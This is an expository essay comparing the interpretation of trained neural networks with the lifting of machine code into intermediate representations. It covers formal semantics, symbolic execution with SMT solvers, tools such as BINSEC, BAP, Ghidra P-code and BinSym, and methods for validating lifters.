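# Extracting programs from trained neural networks compared with lifting machine code

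## Machine code, trained networks and the comparison between them

Program extraction produces an explicit program, such as a finite automaton or a few lines of Python, from a trained neural network. Binary lifting does something similar for ordinary software. A lifter takes a compiled program, a string of bytes meant for a processor, and translates each machine instruction into an intermediate representation, a small language that makes every effect of the instruction explicit. Analysts can then treat the program as a mathematical object, for instance by running it on symbols instead of values (symbolic execution).

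Interpretability researchers have compared trained networks to machine code for years. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described their goal as working out a network's computations the way a programmer might convert a complicated binary into readable source code. They hoped that this would explain the safety problems of existing models and perhaps help anticipate those of models not yet built. The resemblance is real, but it is not obvious what in a network corresponds to an instruction.

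### From source code to machine instructions

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, with names, types and comments. A compiler translates it into machine code, a sequence of instructions for a particular processor. The processor's instruction set is the documented list of operations it can perform, with their encodings and effects. The operations are small, such as copying a value from memory into a register (one of a few storage slots inside the processor), adding two registers, or jumping to another instruction if the last result was zero. Assembly language is nearly the same as machine code, with a short word such as `add` in place of each byte pattern.

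Suppose a payroll program adds an employee's salary to a bonus, and the source code reads `employee->salary + bonus`. The compiled version might be two instructions:

```
mov eax, [rdi+8]
add eax, esi
```

The `mov` loads the value eight bytes past the address in register `rdi`, and the `add` adds the contents of register `esi` to it. The code no longer identifies an employee, a salary or a bonus, and the field `salary` remains only as the number 8. *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on finding known vulnerabilities in binaries, likewise notes that compilation removes variable names and types and turns the fields of a data structure into constant memory offsets. Vendors commonly strip out the table of function names as well, so an analyst's tools must work out where each function begins and ends.

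Compilation also obscures the program's structure. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, by Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), notes that loops and conditionals become jumps, and that optimizations such as inlining, which copies the body of one function into another, make the relation between source and binary even harder to see. Many different source programs can compile to the same machine code. *SoK*, a survey of source code recovery by Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), explains that a decompiler (a tool that turns machine code back into something like C) therefore cannot recover the original deterministically. The practical goal is a readable program that behaves the same way.

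Decompilers differ in detail but share a workflow, which *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) describes. A loader parses the file and a disassembler turns the bytes into assembly. The tool then works on an intermediate representation that makes registers, memory and side effects explicit. Further analyses infer variables, types and loops, and the last stage prints C-like code. The tool prints placeholders for information it cannot recover. For example, a function that has lost its name appears as `FUN_0013a1f0` and its first argument as `param_1`. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) gives other placeholders, including `undefined4`, which marks a four-byte value whose type the tool could not determine. An analyst reading such output can be certain that two numbers are added without knowing that one of them is a salary.

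### Formal semantics

That certainty rests on a formal semantics: a rule that assigns each expression of a language an exact mathematical meaning, and builds the meaning of a whole from its parts. Software Foundations' *Smallstep*, a chapter of an online textbook, has about the smallest example possible. The language contains constants, written `C n`, and sums, written `P t1 t2`. Two rules give it a meaning:

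- `C n` evaluates to the number `n`.
- If `t1` evaluates to `n1` and `t2` evaluates to `n2`, then `P t1 t2` evaluates to `n1 + n2`.

The expression `P (C 2) (P (C 1) (C 3))` evaluates to 6, because its inner sum evaluates to 4. Two rules cover every expression in this language, of any length, so they allow proofs about all of them at once. For a step-by-step version of the rules, the chapter proves that each expression has at most one possible next step and that evaluation never gets stuck before it reaches a number. Richer languages contain expressions that make no sense, such as the sum of a number and a list. According to Software Foundations, the natural choice is to give such expressions no value.

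Machine instructions can have a semantics of the same kind, though a much larger one. The state of the machine is the contents of its registers and memory, and the meaning of an instruction is a function from the state before it to the state after it. For example, `add eax, esi` adds the contents of `esi` to `eax`, wraps around if the sum does not fit in 32 bits, and sets several one-bit flags that later jumps may depend on.

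This is a narrow sense of "meaning", because a semantics defines what an expression computes but not what its numbers stand for. The rules would be the same whether the 6 above was a price or a number of eggs.

### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is also a function made up of small arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes while processing an input are its activations. The fixed numbers it uses in the computation are its parameters. Most of these are weights, which it multiplies by activations. A typical layer multiplies a list of activations by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function to each result. Each number this produces is the activation of one neuron. The simplest such nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with two inputs might compute `ReLU(2a − b + 1)`. For a = 3 and b = 4 the result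 is 3, and for a = 1 and b = 5 it is 0.

Steps such as matrix multiplication and ReLU are tensor operations, which act on arrays of numbers called tensors. Engineers choose a network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its tensor operations. The parameters, often billions of them, come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them little by little to improve the network's results on examples. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the field that tries to reverse engineer networks, Chris Olah pointed out that training has no source code step. Software engineers go from a goal to source code and then to a binary, whereas training goes straight from a goal to parameters. Since nobody ever wrote source code for a trained network, there is no original text to approximate, as there is when decompiling a binary.

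Most work on program extraction concerns two architectures. A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the state vector, from each step to the next. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, define it as a function `g` that takes the old state and the next input and returns the new state:

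`h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1))`

If the task is to accept or reject sequences, another function classifies the state after the last symbol. The network is then close to a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state according to a fixed table. But the network's state is a vector of real numbers, so it may have infinitely many states.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes all the positions of a text in parallel through a fixed stack of layers, rather than compressing everything it has seen so far into one state vector. In the standard account, by Elhage and colleagues, an embedding turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is the start of the residual stream at that position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and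 the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

The layers alternate between two types. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU and multiplies by another matrix, at each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head does the following with the vectors `x_1, x_2, ...` in the stream:

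1. It computes a value vector for each position, `v_j = W_V x_j`.
2. It scores how relevant position j is to position i by taking the dot product of `W_Q x_i` and `W_K x_j`.
3. It applies softmax to the scores for position i. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive fractions that sum to 1, so that scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. Call these fractions `A_ij`.
4. It averages the value vectors with these fractions, `r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j`, and adds `W_O r_i` to the stream at position i.

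The matrices `W_Q`, `W_K`, `W_V` and `W_O` are parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block.

Layers take their input from the residual stream through one matrix and add their output to it through another. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, would therefore not change the model's behavior. This means no individual coordinate of the stream is special, unlike a processor's registers, which come with labels.

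### Olah's comparison

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) made an early version of the comparison with machine code in *Visualizing Weights*, a study of a network that classifies images. They likened the network's weights to compiled assembly instructions and its neurons, roughly, to registers or variables. A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons it connects respond to, so they first labeled each neuron with a synthetic picture that excites it strongly. They could then see from the weights, for example, that a car-detecting neuron responds more to windows in the upper part of its field of view and to wheels in the lower part.

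In June 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set the comparison out in full:

| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| The compiled binary | The parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | The architecture |
| Memory (the program's state) | Activations of a layer |
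| A variable, or a location in memory | A neuron, or a feature direction |

A feature is, loosely, a property that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A feature direction is a combination of neurons that represents a feature.

Olah argues that nobody can understand a large network by going through its possible inputs, because their number grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Ordinary programs have the same problem, but reverse engineers can still understand them because the code is a finite description of behavior over all those inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description. But code is readable only to someone who understands its variables. For example, `y = x + 5` conveys little until the reader knows what `x` and `y` are. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide memory into variables and work out what each one holds.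 Olah concludes that the matching job for networks, dividing activations into pieces that people can understand independently, is arguably the central task of the field.

Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages ordinary programs to keep one piece of information in one place. Olah suggests that ReLU and related activation functions similarly encourage networks to align features with neurons, because they act on one neuron at a time. However, features often do not align with neurons. Anthropic's 2023 post *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, if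 the features seldom occur together. Olah mentions toy networks that fit five features into two dimensions.

### What counts as an instruction

Olah's table has no row for instructions. In the accompanying text, Olah follows Voss and colleagues in comparing parameters to binary instructions, since each parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones. This comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with the row that pairs the architecture with the processor. A processor has an instruction set, so if the architecture is the processor, a network's instructions are the operations the architecture performs, such as matrix multiplication, addition, ReLU and softmax. The parameters look more like the constants in a program, such as the 8 in `[rdi+8]`.

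On this reading, we know a network's primitives, the basic operations from which everything else follows. Engineers wrote down the short list before training began, and each operation has an exact mathematical definition. In a post, Anthropic writes, "We understand the math of the trained network exactly," but adds that researchers do not understand why that math results in the behavior they see.

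Explanations of a network's behavior use a different vocabulary. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A primitive step is something like "a window above a wheel excites the car detector". No manual lists these steps, and the word "feature" has no agreed definition. Olah prefers to call features the independent units into which a representation decomposes, though he admits this is fuzzy. He prefers it to defining features as properties people can name, which would exclude any that people don't understand, or as any function of the input, which would make an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats as good a feature as cars. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey, formally defines features as directions in activation space but does not specify which of the infinitely many directions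 count.

Researchers also disagree about which units to break a network into. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that neurons, attention heads and whole layers do not always correspond to individual, interpretable computations. They instead split the weight matrices into many simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any given input. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces they found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in MLP layers give as sparse a description as the features that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained for that purpose. These approaches would produce different lists of instructions for the same model.

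The neuron from earlier, `ReLU(2a − b + 1)`, is fully defined as a tensor operation, since anyone can compute its value for any a and b. It works as a step in an explanation only if a and b stand for something, and if a is active for both citations and Korean text, there may be no short way to say what the neuron detects. The payroll program has the same two levels. A lifter handles only the lower one, so it recovers the addition, but the analyst has to work out that it involves a salary.

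The claim that networks lack the well-defined primitives of machine code is false if a primitive is a tensor operation, but true, at least for now, if it is a feature or a circuit. Yet analysts learn a great deal from lifted binaries, while researchers have mostly failed to translate large networks into programs that people can read. This may be because nobody knows what a network's working units are, because those units would lack a formal meaning even if someone found them, or for another reason, such as the number of parameters or the fact that there was never any source code to recover.

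## How a lifter gives machine instructions a formal meaning

A lifter processes a binary one instruction at a time. It decodes the bytes into an operation and its operands, then writes out everything the instruction does in the intermediate representation. Other tools then turn the result into formulas for a solver. The instruction `add al, 0x20`, for the x86 processors in most PCs, illustrates these steps. It adds 32 to `al`, the lowest eight bits of the register `eax`. The prefix `0x` marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.

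### One addition, from bytes to a formula

The instruction is two bytes, `04 20`. The first is the code for "add a constant to `al`" and the second is the constant. x86 instructions vary in length, so the lifter cannot locate the next one until it has decoded this one. Decoding is easier for RISC-V, an open instruction set that much of the research uses, because the operands are in fixed positions. RISC-V's *divu* (2024), the reference page for unsigned division, shows the number of the destination register in bits 7 to 11 of the instruction and the numbers of the two source registers in bits 15 to 19 and 20 to 24.

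After decoding, translating the instruction as `al := al + 0x20` leaves out some of its effects. Suppose `al` holds 0xF0, or 240. The sum is 272, or 0x110, which needs nine bits. The processor keeps the lowest eight, so `al` ends up as 0x10, or 16, and the ninth bit goes into a one-bit register called the carry flag. The addition also sets five other flags, and the next instruction may be a jump that depends on one of them. Brumley, Jager and colleagues recall in *BAP* (2011), their paper on the Binary Analysis Platform, that their first tool translated x86 code straight into C and left these effects implicit, which made it hard to analyze where a program would jump.

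BINSEC, an analysis platform from the French research institute CEA, writes the effects out. Bardin and Bonichon (2017), in *BINSEC*, a tutorial, show its translation of `04 16`, which is the same instruction with another constant. With 0x20 as the constant, and in slightly simplified notation, most of the translation looks like this:

| Statement | Result if `al` is 0xF0 |
|---|---|
| `res := al + 0x20`, in eight bits | 0x10 |
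| `OF := (al{7} = 0) & (al{7} ≠ res{7})` | 0 |
| `SF := res <s 0` | 0 |
| `ZF := (res = 0)` | 0 |
| `PF := not (res{0} xor ... xor res{7})` | 0 |
| `CF := (al + 0x20){8}`, in nine bits | 1 |
| `al := res` | 0x10 |
| `goto` the next instruction | |

Bits are numbered from zero, so `{7}` selects the top bit of a byte, and `<s` compares two numbers as signed. `CF` is the carry flag. `OF` records whether the sum is wrong when the bits are read as signed numbers. Read this way, 0xF0 is −16, and −16 + 32 = 16 is correct, so `OF` is 0. `SF` records whether the result is negative, `ZF` whether it is zero, and `PF` whether it has an even number of ones. The assignment to `al` comes late because the flag formulas need its old value.

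The table omits a sixth flag, `AF`, which should record a carry out of the lowest four bits. The tutorial's output uses the same formula for `AF` as for `CF`, so `AF` would be 1 for this sum instead of the 0 a real processor gives.

Each of these statements is an equation between bit vectors, which are numbers with a fixed count of bits. It therefore carries over almost word for word into the input language of an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To find out whether the addition can ever set the carry flag, an analyst leaves `al` unknown and runs this query:

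```
(declare-const al (_ BitVec 8))
(define-fun res () (_ BitVec 8) (bvadd al #x20))
(assert (bvult res al))
(check-sat)
```

`bvadd` is addition that wraps around, and `bvult` is "less than" for unsigned numbers. The third line expresses the carry differently from BINSEC. It follows Brumley and colleagues' translation of an addition, in which a carry has occurred if the result is smaller than the old value. The solver returns `sat`, which means that some value of `al` satisfies the condition. The solver can also produce such a value, which may be anything from 0xE0 upward.

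A similar query can determine whether the two formulas for the carry always agree. The analyst asks the solver for a value of `al` on which they differ, and it returns `unsat` because there is none. With eight bits, the analyst could instead try all 256 values, but the same query also works for 64-bit registers, which have too many values to try.

### Intermediate representations

BINSEC's representation, DBA (short for dynamic bitvector automata), is small enough to print in full. This is its grammar, lightly reworded, from Recoules, Bardin and colleagues (2019), in *Get rid of inline assembly through verification-oriented lifting*:

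```
instruction ::= place := expr
              | goto expr
              | if expr then goto expr else goto expr

place       ::= variable | @[expr]n

expr        ::= constant | place
              | unary expr
              | expr binary expr
              | expr ? expr : expr
```

The form `@[expr]n` stands for the memory of size n at the address given by `expr`. The last line is a conditional, which evaluates to the second expression if the first is true and to the third otherwise. The unary operators negate a number, flip its bits, widen it or extract some of its bits. The binary operators do arithmetic, bitwise logic, shifts, comparisons and concatenation, with separate signed and unsigned versions where the two differ.

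There are two kinds of data, bit vectors and memory, and three kinds of instruction: assignments, jumps and conditionals. A loop is a jump backward. According to Recoules and colleagues, this is enough to express what x86 and ARM instructions compute. Their tool leaves out floating-point instructions, which work on approximations of real numbers and are hard for every part of the toolchain to handle. BAP did not support them in 2011 either.

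Processor manuals leave some effects of instructions undefined. On x86, for example, the flag `AF` is undefined after a left shift. BAP's representation has an expression `unknown` for such cases, and the version of DBA in the BINSEC tutorial has an instruction `undefined`. An analysis can then allow for every possible value instead of relying on one observed in a test.

Other representations do much the same work with different design choices. BAP's language, BIL, treats the whole memory as a value. In the notation of Griffin, Dongol and Raad (2025), in *IsaBIL*, storing the 64-bit register `X10` looks like this:

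`mem := mem with [X8 - 0x18, el]:u64 <- X10`

The right-hand side denotes a new memory that matches the old one except at the address `X8 - 0x18`, and `el` specifies that the lowest byte comes first. Expressions in BIL never change anything, so an analysis only has to look for changes in assignments. Brumley and colleagues credit this simplicity for keeping the core of their symbolic executor to 250 lines of code.

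Valgrind, which monitors programs while they run, uses a representation named VEX. The developers of angr, another binary analysis platform, adopted VEX because good support for translating binaries into it already existed. angr's documentation, *Intermediate Representation*, describes VEX as free of side effects. However, when Brumley and colleagues used VEX in a predecessor of BAP, they had to add effects of x86 instructions that it left implicit.

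Ghidra, the reverse engineering tool that the US National Security Agency released as open source, translates machine instructions into P-code. Nearly every P-code operation can change only its single output, according to Ghidra's *P-Code Reference Manual* (2023), so one machine instruction with many effects becomes many operations. *A Formal Semantics for P-Code* (Naus, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2022) gives an example in which one x86 comparison becomes 13 operations.

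Several lifters, such as LLVM-MCTOLL and RetDec, instead produce the representation used by LLVM, a popular compiler toolkit. *ATLAS* (2026) explains that this lets compiler tools analyze and transform the recovered program, provided that it has explicit control flow, consistent types and well-defined memory operations. The drawback is that a compiler's representation usually means whatever the compiler does with it. *Accurate and Extensible Symbolic Execution of Binary Code based on Formal ISA* (Tempel, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a formal semantics may exist, but only as a secondary product that can stop matching the compiler's actual behavior.

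An intermediate representation can thus look precise without having a formal semantics, and P-code is the clearest case. Ghidra translates each machine instruction into P-code separately, then simplifies the result into "high" P-code, from which it generates C. Naus and colleagues show that high P-code, as it stands, cannot have an executable semantics because it lacks necessary information. One of its instructions selects a value according to which block of code ran before it, but lists only the possible values, not the block each belongs to. They worked out the order of the values by experiment, added the missing addresses and defined a semantics for the extended language.

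People built verification and decompilation tools on high P-code before it had a formal semantics. A translation can evidently be useful without one, but its users cannot establish that an analysis is correct.

### Symbolic execution and a division by zero

While a symbolic execution engine runs a program, it collects the conditions under which the program takes each path. An example program from the BINSEC tutorial reads two inputs, `x` and `y`, and sets `z` to `2 * y`. It then tests whether `z` equals `x` and, if so, whether `x > y + 10`.

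The engine calls the unknown inputs x0 and y0. After the assignment, `z` holds the expression 2·y0 instead of a number. To reach the code behind both tests, the inputs must satisfy

`2·y0 = x0` and `x0 > y0 + 10`

This conjunction is the path condition. The solver might return y0 = 11 and x0 = 22, a test input that takes this path. If it returned `unsat`, no input could take this path.

Tempel and colleagues use an example in which the source code is misleading. It comes down to this, with `x`, `y` and `z` as unsigned 32-bit integers:

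```
z = x / y;
if (x < z)
    fail();
```

Dividing one unsigned integer by another normally doesn't make it larger, so a programmer would expect `fail` never to run. The exception is division by zero, which C leaves undefined. The compiler can therefore assume it never happens and omit a check, so what the binary does when the divisor is zero depends on the processor.

The two instructions that matter are `DIVU`, unsigned division, and `BLTU`, a branch that depends on an unsigned "less than". When the divisor is zero, RISC-V defines the result of `DIVU` as 0xffffffff, the largest unsigned 32-bit number, which has every bit set to 1. RISC-V's *"M" Extension for Integer Multiplication and Division* gives two reasons for not raising an exception. The exception would have been the only arithmetic exception of its kind in the standard instruction set, and a simple division circuit produces all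 ones anyway.

With `x` and `y` as symbols, `DIVU` contributes an expression for `z` and `BLTU` contributes the condition. The query is then roughly as follows, where `ite` means "if, then, else" and `bvudiv` is unsigned division:

```
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(declare-const y (_ BitVec 32))
(define-fun z () (_ BitVec 32)
  (ite (= y #x00000000) #xffffffff (bvudiv x y)))
(assert (bvult x z))
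(check-sat)
```

The solver returns `sat`. Every solution has y = 0, and x can be anything except 0xffffffff. A nonzero y can't be a solution because the quotient would be at most x. An analyst reading only the C code would miss this failure, and so would a tool that shares the compiler's assumption. On x86 the same division would raise an exception, so the right answer also depends on the instruction set.

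Bardin and Bonichon make a related point with a C program that writes to the same memory through two pointers of different types, which compilers may assume never overlap. Compiled with GCC 7.2, the program printed 1 at the two lowest optimization levels and 0 at the next. Each binary has a single meaning even though the source does not, because a processor has to do something even where the language definition leaves the behavior undefined. In this respect, lifting has an easier starting point than source code analysis.

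### Why the meaning of a sequence follows from its parts

Let s be the state of the machine, including the flags and the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Write ⟦i⟧ for the function from state to state that is the meaning of an instruction i. The meaning of two instructions in a row is then the composition of their functions:

`⟦i1; i2⟧(s) = ⟦i2⟧(⟦i1⟧(s))`

For example, suppose the jump `jc target` follows the addition from earlier. The addition's function sets the carry flag to 1 exactly when the old `al` is at least 0xE0, and the jump's function sets the program counter to `target` exactly when the carry flag is 1. Substituting the first function into the second shows, without a separate rule for an addition followed by a jump, that the program jumps exactly when `al` was at least 0xE0 at the start.

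This works because instructions affect one another only through the state, and the lifter has recorded every change each instruction makes to it. If the lifter had translated the addition as only `al := al + 0x20`, the sum would still be right, but the composition would take the wrong branch for some inputs.

Griffin and colleagues state the same principle as a rule for BIL. If statement s1 takes the machine from state 1 to state 2, and the remaining statements take it from state 2 to state 3, then the whole sequence takes it from state 1 to state 3. While encoding BIL in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, they found that the sequencing rules in BAP's manual could not carry out several statements as one step, and they corrected the rules. A second rule handles jumps by decoding the instruction at the address in the program counter, applying its meaning and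 repeating from wherever the program counter then points.

Composition also lets analysts prove something about a piece of code once and reuse the result. Griffin and colleagues did this with cURL, a library programs use to transfer data over the internet. One of its internal functions could free the same block of memory twice, an error that may let an attacker control what the program later writes there. They established the error in that function, then reused the result along a chain of four functions to show that an outside program could trigger it.

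HolBA, a library for the proof assistant HOL4, applies composition inside the symbolic executor. *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* (Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) begins with a function that adds one to its argument. Its main instruction, `addi a0, a0, 1`, becomes a single assignment in HolBA's representation. The goal is to prove that if `a0` held v before the function ran, it holds v + 1 afterward.

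For longer programs, the tool derives a symbolic result for each instruction and joins the results with rules that Palmskog and colleagues proved sound. It sends side conditions, such as whether a path is possible, to the solver Z3. Lifting and symbolically executing 847 instructions of ChaCha20, an encryption algorithm, took a few minutes. Palmskog and colleagues then proved that the binary's main loop matches a mathematical description of the algorithm, but they did not prove that the encryption is secure.

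Composition gives a long program an exact meaning, but the formula for it may be enormous. Brumley and colleagues note that the formula's size can grow as 2ⁿ for n statements with the textbook method, but only as n² with better algorithms. They routinely solved formulas of hundreds of megabytes, which covered hundreds of thousands of instructions. Discarding effects that nothing uses, such as flags that no later instruction reads, also helps. In their experiments, simplifications of this kind cut the time for generating and solving formulas by a factor of 4.5 and let them solve 81% of the formulas they previously couldn't.

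Branches cause a separate problem because each one can double the number of paths. Tempel and colleagues ran several engines on a bubble sort with a fixed-size input and found 720 paths, presumably one for each way of ordering six items. They found 5,040 paths for an insertion sort, which matches the number of ways to order seven items.

### From manuals to machine-readable specifications

Lifter developers have traditionally read the processor's manual and written a translation for each instruction by hand. This is slow and error-prone. Tempel and colleagues point out that such manuals can run to thousands of pages of ordinary prose, and that the base version of ARMv8, an instruction set for phones and many other devices, has 472 instructions. RISC-V, another instruction set, keeps growing, and by August 2024 it had 41 ratified extensions, 12 of them from that year.

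A formal specification replaces the prose with a program. Sail is a language for writing such specifications, and RISC-V chose a Sail model as its official one in 2019. Arm also publishes an official machine-readable specification. RISC-V's reference page for `divu` gives the instruction in Sail and in a second language, IDL. When the divisor is zero, the IDL version assigns a string of ones, and the Sail version sets the quotient to −1, which has the same bit pattern. Both versions state the special case from the division example explicitly, in a form a tool can read directly.

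Such a specification is most useful if the same text can serve several purposes. In *Versatile and Flexible Modelling of the RISC-V Instruction Set Architecture*, Tempel, Brandt and Lüth (2023) use a toy set of five instructions to explain why this is difficult. Their first model is a function that takes an instruction and a state and returns the new state. It runs programs correctly, but to count memory accesses as well, they have to restate all five instructions, including those that never access memory, and a real instruction set often has more than 80.

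Their solution is to describe each instruction as a series of more basic operations and to leave the meaning of those operations open. An addition, for instance, consists of four steps:

1. Read the first source register.
2. Read the second source register.
3. Write the sum of the two values to the destination register.
4. Advance the program counter.

An interpreter then gives the basic operations a meaning. With the same instruction descriptions, an interpreter whose registers hold numbers is a simulator, and one whose registers hold symbolic expressions is a symbolic execution engine. Tempel, Brandt and Lüth built LibRISCV, a model of RISC-V written in Haskell, in this way. *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (2021) had taken a similar approach, using one Haskell description of RISC-V for simulation, proofs in the proof assistant Coq, and automated checking of programs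 and processor designs.

BinSym, the engine that Tempel and colleagues used for the division example, is a symbolic interpreter for LibRISCV. LibRISCV's specification of `DIVU` reads the two operands, writes all ones if the divisor is zero and writes the quotient otherwise. BinSym translates each basic operation, such as writing a register or dividing, into Z3's language. It also translates the choice between two cases, so it contains no code specific to `DIVU`.

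Whenever such a choice depends on a symbol, BinSym uses Z3 to check whether each case is possible, then reruns the program from the start with suitable inputs for each unexplored path. This applies to the choice inside `DIVU` too, so when a program divides by an unknown number, BinSym automatically checks whether that number can be zero. The engine is about 1,000 lines of Haskell, and the specification is another 1,500.

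To test how easily the design extends, Tempel and colleagues invented an instruction, `MADD`, that multiplies two registers and adds a third. Seven lines in YAML, a plain format for structured data, describe its encoding. They include a mask, which selects the bits that identify the instruction, and the value that those bits must have. Existing tools generate the decoder from this description. Seven lines of Haskell describe the effect:

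`rd := (lowest 32 bits of rs1 × rs2) + rs3`

BinSym needed no changes because it could already translate every basic operation that `MADD` uses. A conventional lifter would have needed a new translation of the instruction into its intermediate representation. The same 14 lines should also let LibRISCV's ordinary simulator run `MADD`.

On five test programs, BinSym found as many paths as two other engines, BINSEC and SymEx-VP, including 11,424 in a parser from RIOT, an operating system for small devices. The original version of angr missed paths in two of the programs because its hand-written RISC-V lifter had errors. BinSym was slower than BINSEC, which is mature and heavily optimized, but faster than SymEx-VP and angr, so the extra layer does not seem to make symbolic execution impractical.

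The case for BinSym rests partly on the authority of its formal specification, LibRISCV, and this part of the case is weaker than it first appears. LibRISCV is not the official Sail model. Researchers, several of whom also built BinSym, wrote its descriptions of what instructions do, and they could have misread the manual just as the author of a lifter could. The translation of basic operations into Z3's language is also handwritten, and Tempel and colleagues leave a proof of its correctness to future work. Still, there is much less of it to get wrong, and an error in the specification would also affect the simulator, where ordinary test programs might expose it.

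## How lifters are checked and what they leave unrecovered

A lifter can be wrong even when the instruction set is documented, because a programmer still has to turn the documentation into code. RISC-V has a public manual and a formal specification, yet Tempel and colleagues found five errors in angr's lifter for it. Because of these errors, angr missed paths in two of the five programs they used to test BinSym. In a program that encodes data as text, angr found 125 of the 6,250 paths that BinSym and two other engines found, and in one that parses web addresses it found 8,194 of 8,240. The second gap is under 1%, so an analyst using angr alone would have had little reason to suspect it.

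### A shift by −1

One of the errors concerned shifts by the contents of a register, where the lifter used the register's number instead of its contents. Another affected shifts by a constant, and Tempel and colleagues show its consequences with a short C function. In outline, it does the following with an unsigned 32-bit number `x`:

```
mask := x shifted left by 31 places
if x is 1:    assert that mask equals 0x80000000
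otherwise:    assert that mask differs from 0x80000000
```

Shifting a 32-bit number left by 31 moves its lowest bit to the top and discards the others. The mask is therefore 0x80000000 if `x` is odd and 0 if it is even. The first assertion always holds, but the second is a programmer's mistake because it fails for every odd number except 1.

RISC-V stores the shift amount in five bits, so 31 becomes `11111`. angr's lifter read these bits as a signed number, −1. Read as an unsigned number, −1 is far larger than 32, so the shift presumably pushed out every bit and left a mask of zero for any `x`. angr then falsely reported that the first assertion could fail and missed the real failure of the second. Its developers have since fixed all five errors.

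### Comparing lifters with hardware and with each other

The most direct check is to run each instruction on a real processor and compare the results with those of its lifted version. *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (2026) describes this test for Elevator, a translator for x86 programs. The test used over 100,000 inputs per instruction, some random and others edge cases, such as values that cause an overflow. Elevator also translated a set of benchmark programs, and their outputs all matched those of the originals.

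Random inputs can miss an error that depends on one particular value. *Testing Intermediate Representations for Binary Analysis* (Kim, Faerevaag and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of `bsf`, an x86 instruction that finds the lowest 1 in a number. If a lifter goes wrong only when that 1 is in the top position of a 32-bit number, the only input that reveals the error is 2³¹. A set of 100,000 random inputs has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of including it. Adding edge cases to the test set helps if the tester thinks of the right ones.

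Kim and colleagues used a solver to cover all inputs at once. They knew of no formal specification of a modern processor, so they compared three lifters with each other: BAP, BINSEC and PyVEX, a Python package for the VEX representation that angr uses. Their tool, MeanDiff, has four steps:

1. It generates instructions with many combinations of operands.
2. Each lifter translates every instruction it can handle.
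3. MeanDiff converts the translations into a common language and executes them symbolically, which gives a formula for each register, flag or memory location that the instruction changes.
4. The solver Z3 looks for an input on which the formulas differ.

When lifters translate the same instruction differently, at least one of them is wrong, but a person has to work out which. MeanDiff flagged 65,940 instructions, which Kim and colleagues traced to 24 distinct errors: 14 in BINSEC, 6 in BAP and 4 in PyVEX.

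One of the flagged instructions was `xadd [eax], eax`. It adds `eax` to the number stored at the address in `eax`, stores the sum at that address, and puts the old number from memory into `eax`. Suppose `eax` holds 100 and the memory at address 100 holds 7. The three translations then give these results:

| Lifter | `eax` afterward | Memory afterward |
|---|---|---|
| PyVEX (correct) | 7 | 107 at address 100 |
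| BAP | 107 | 100 at address 100 |
| BINSEC | 7 | 107 at address 7 |

BAP confused the two operands. BINSEC computed the right sum but updated `eax` before using it as the address.

The method assumes that lifters do not share errors, so it can fail when they do. When `push` puts the one-byte constant 0xff on the stack, the processor first extends it as a signed number, to 0xffffffff. The Intel manual mentions this in its prose but not in its pseudocode. BAP and BINSEC both pushed 0x000000ff instead. A majority vote would have favored the wrong answer, and without PyVEX the comparison would have shown no difference. The method also cannot check an instruction that fewer than two lifters can handle. For 32-bit x86, at least two lifters could handle only about 62% of the 323,928 test instructions.

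### Validation against a formal semantics

*A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture* (Dasgupta, Park and colleagues, 2019) provided a formal reference to compare lifters with. Extensive testing of the semantics exposed errors in the x86-64 reference manual, so a lifter that follows the manual exactly can still be wrong.

*Scalable Validation of Binary Lifters* (Dasgupta, Dinesh and colleagues, 2020) used this semantics to check McSema, a mature lifter that produces LLVM's representation. For each instruction, they derived one set of formulas from the x86-64 semantics and another by applying a formal semantics of LLVM to McSema's translation. They then used Z3 to search for an input on which the two sets differ. The check covered every register and flag, including those the instruction should leave unchanged.

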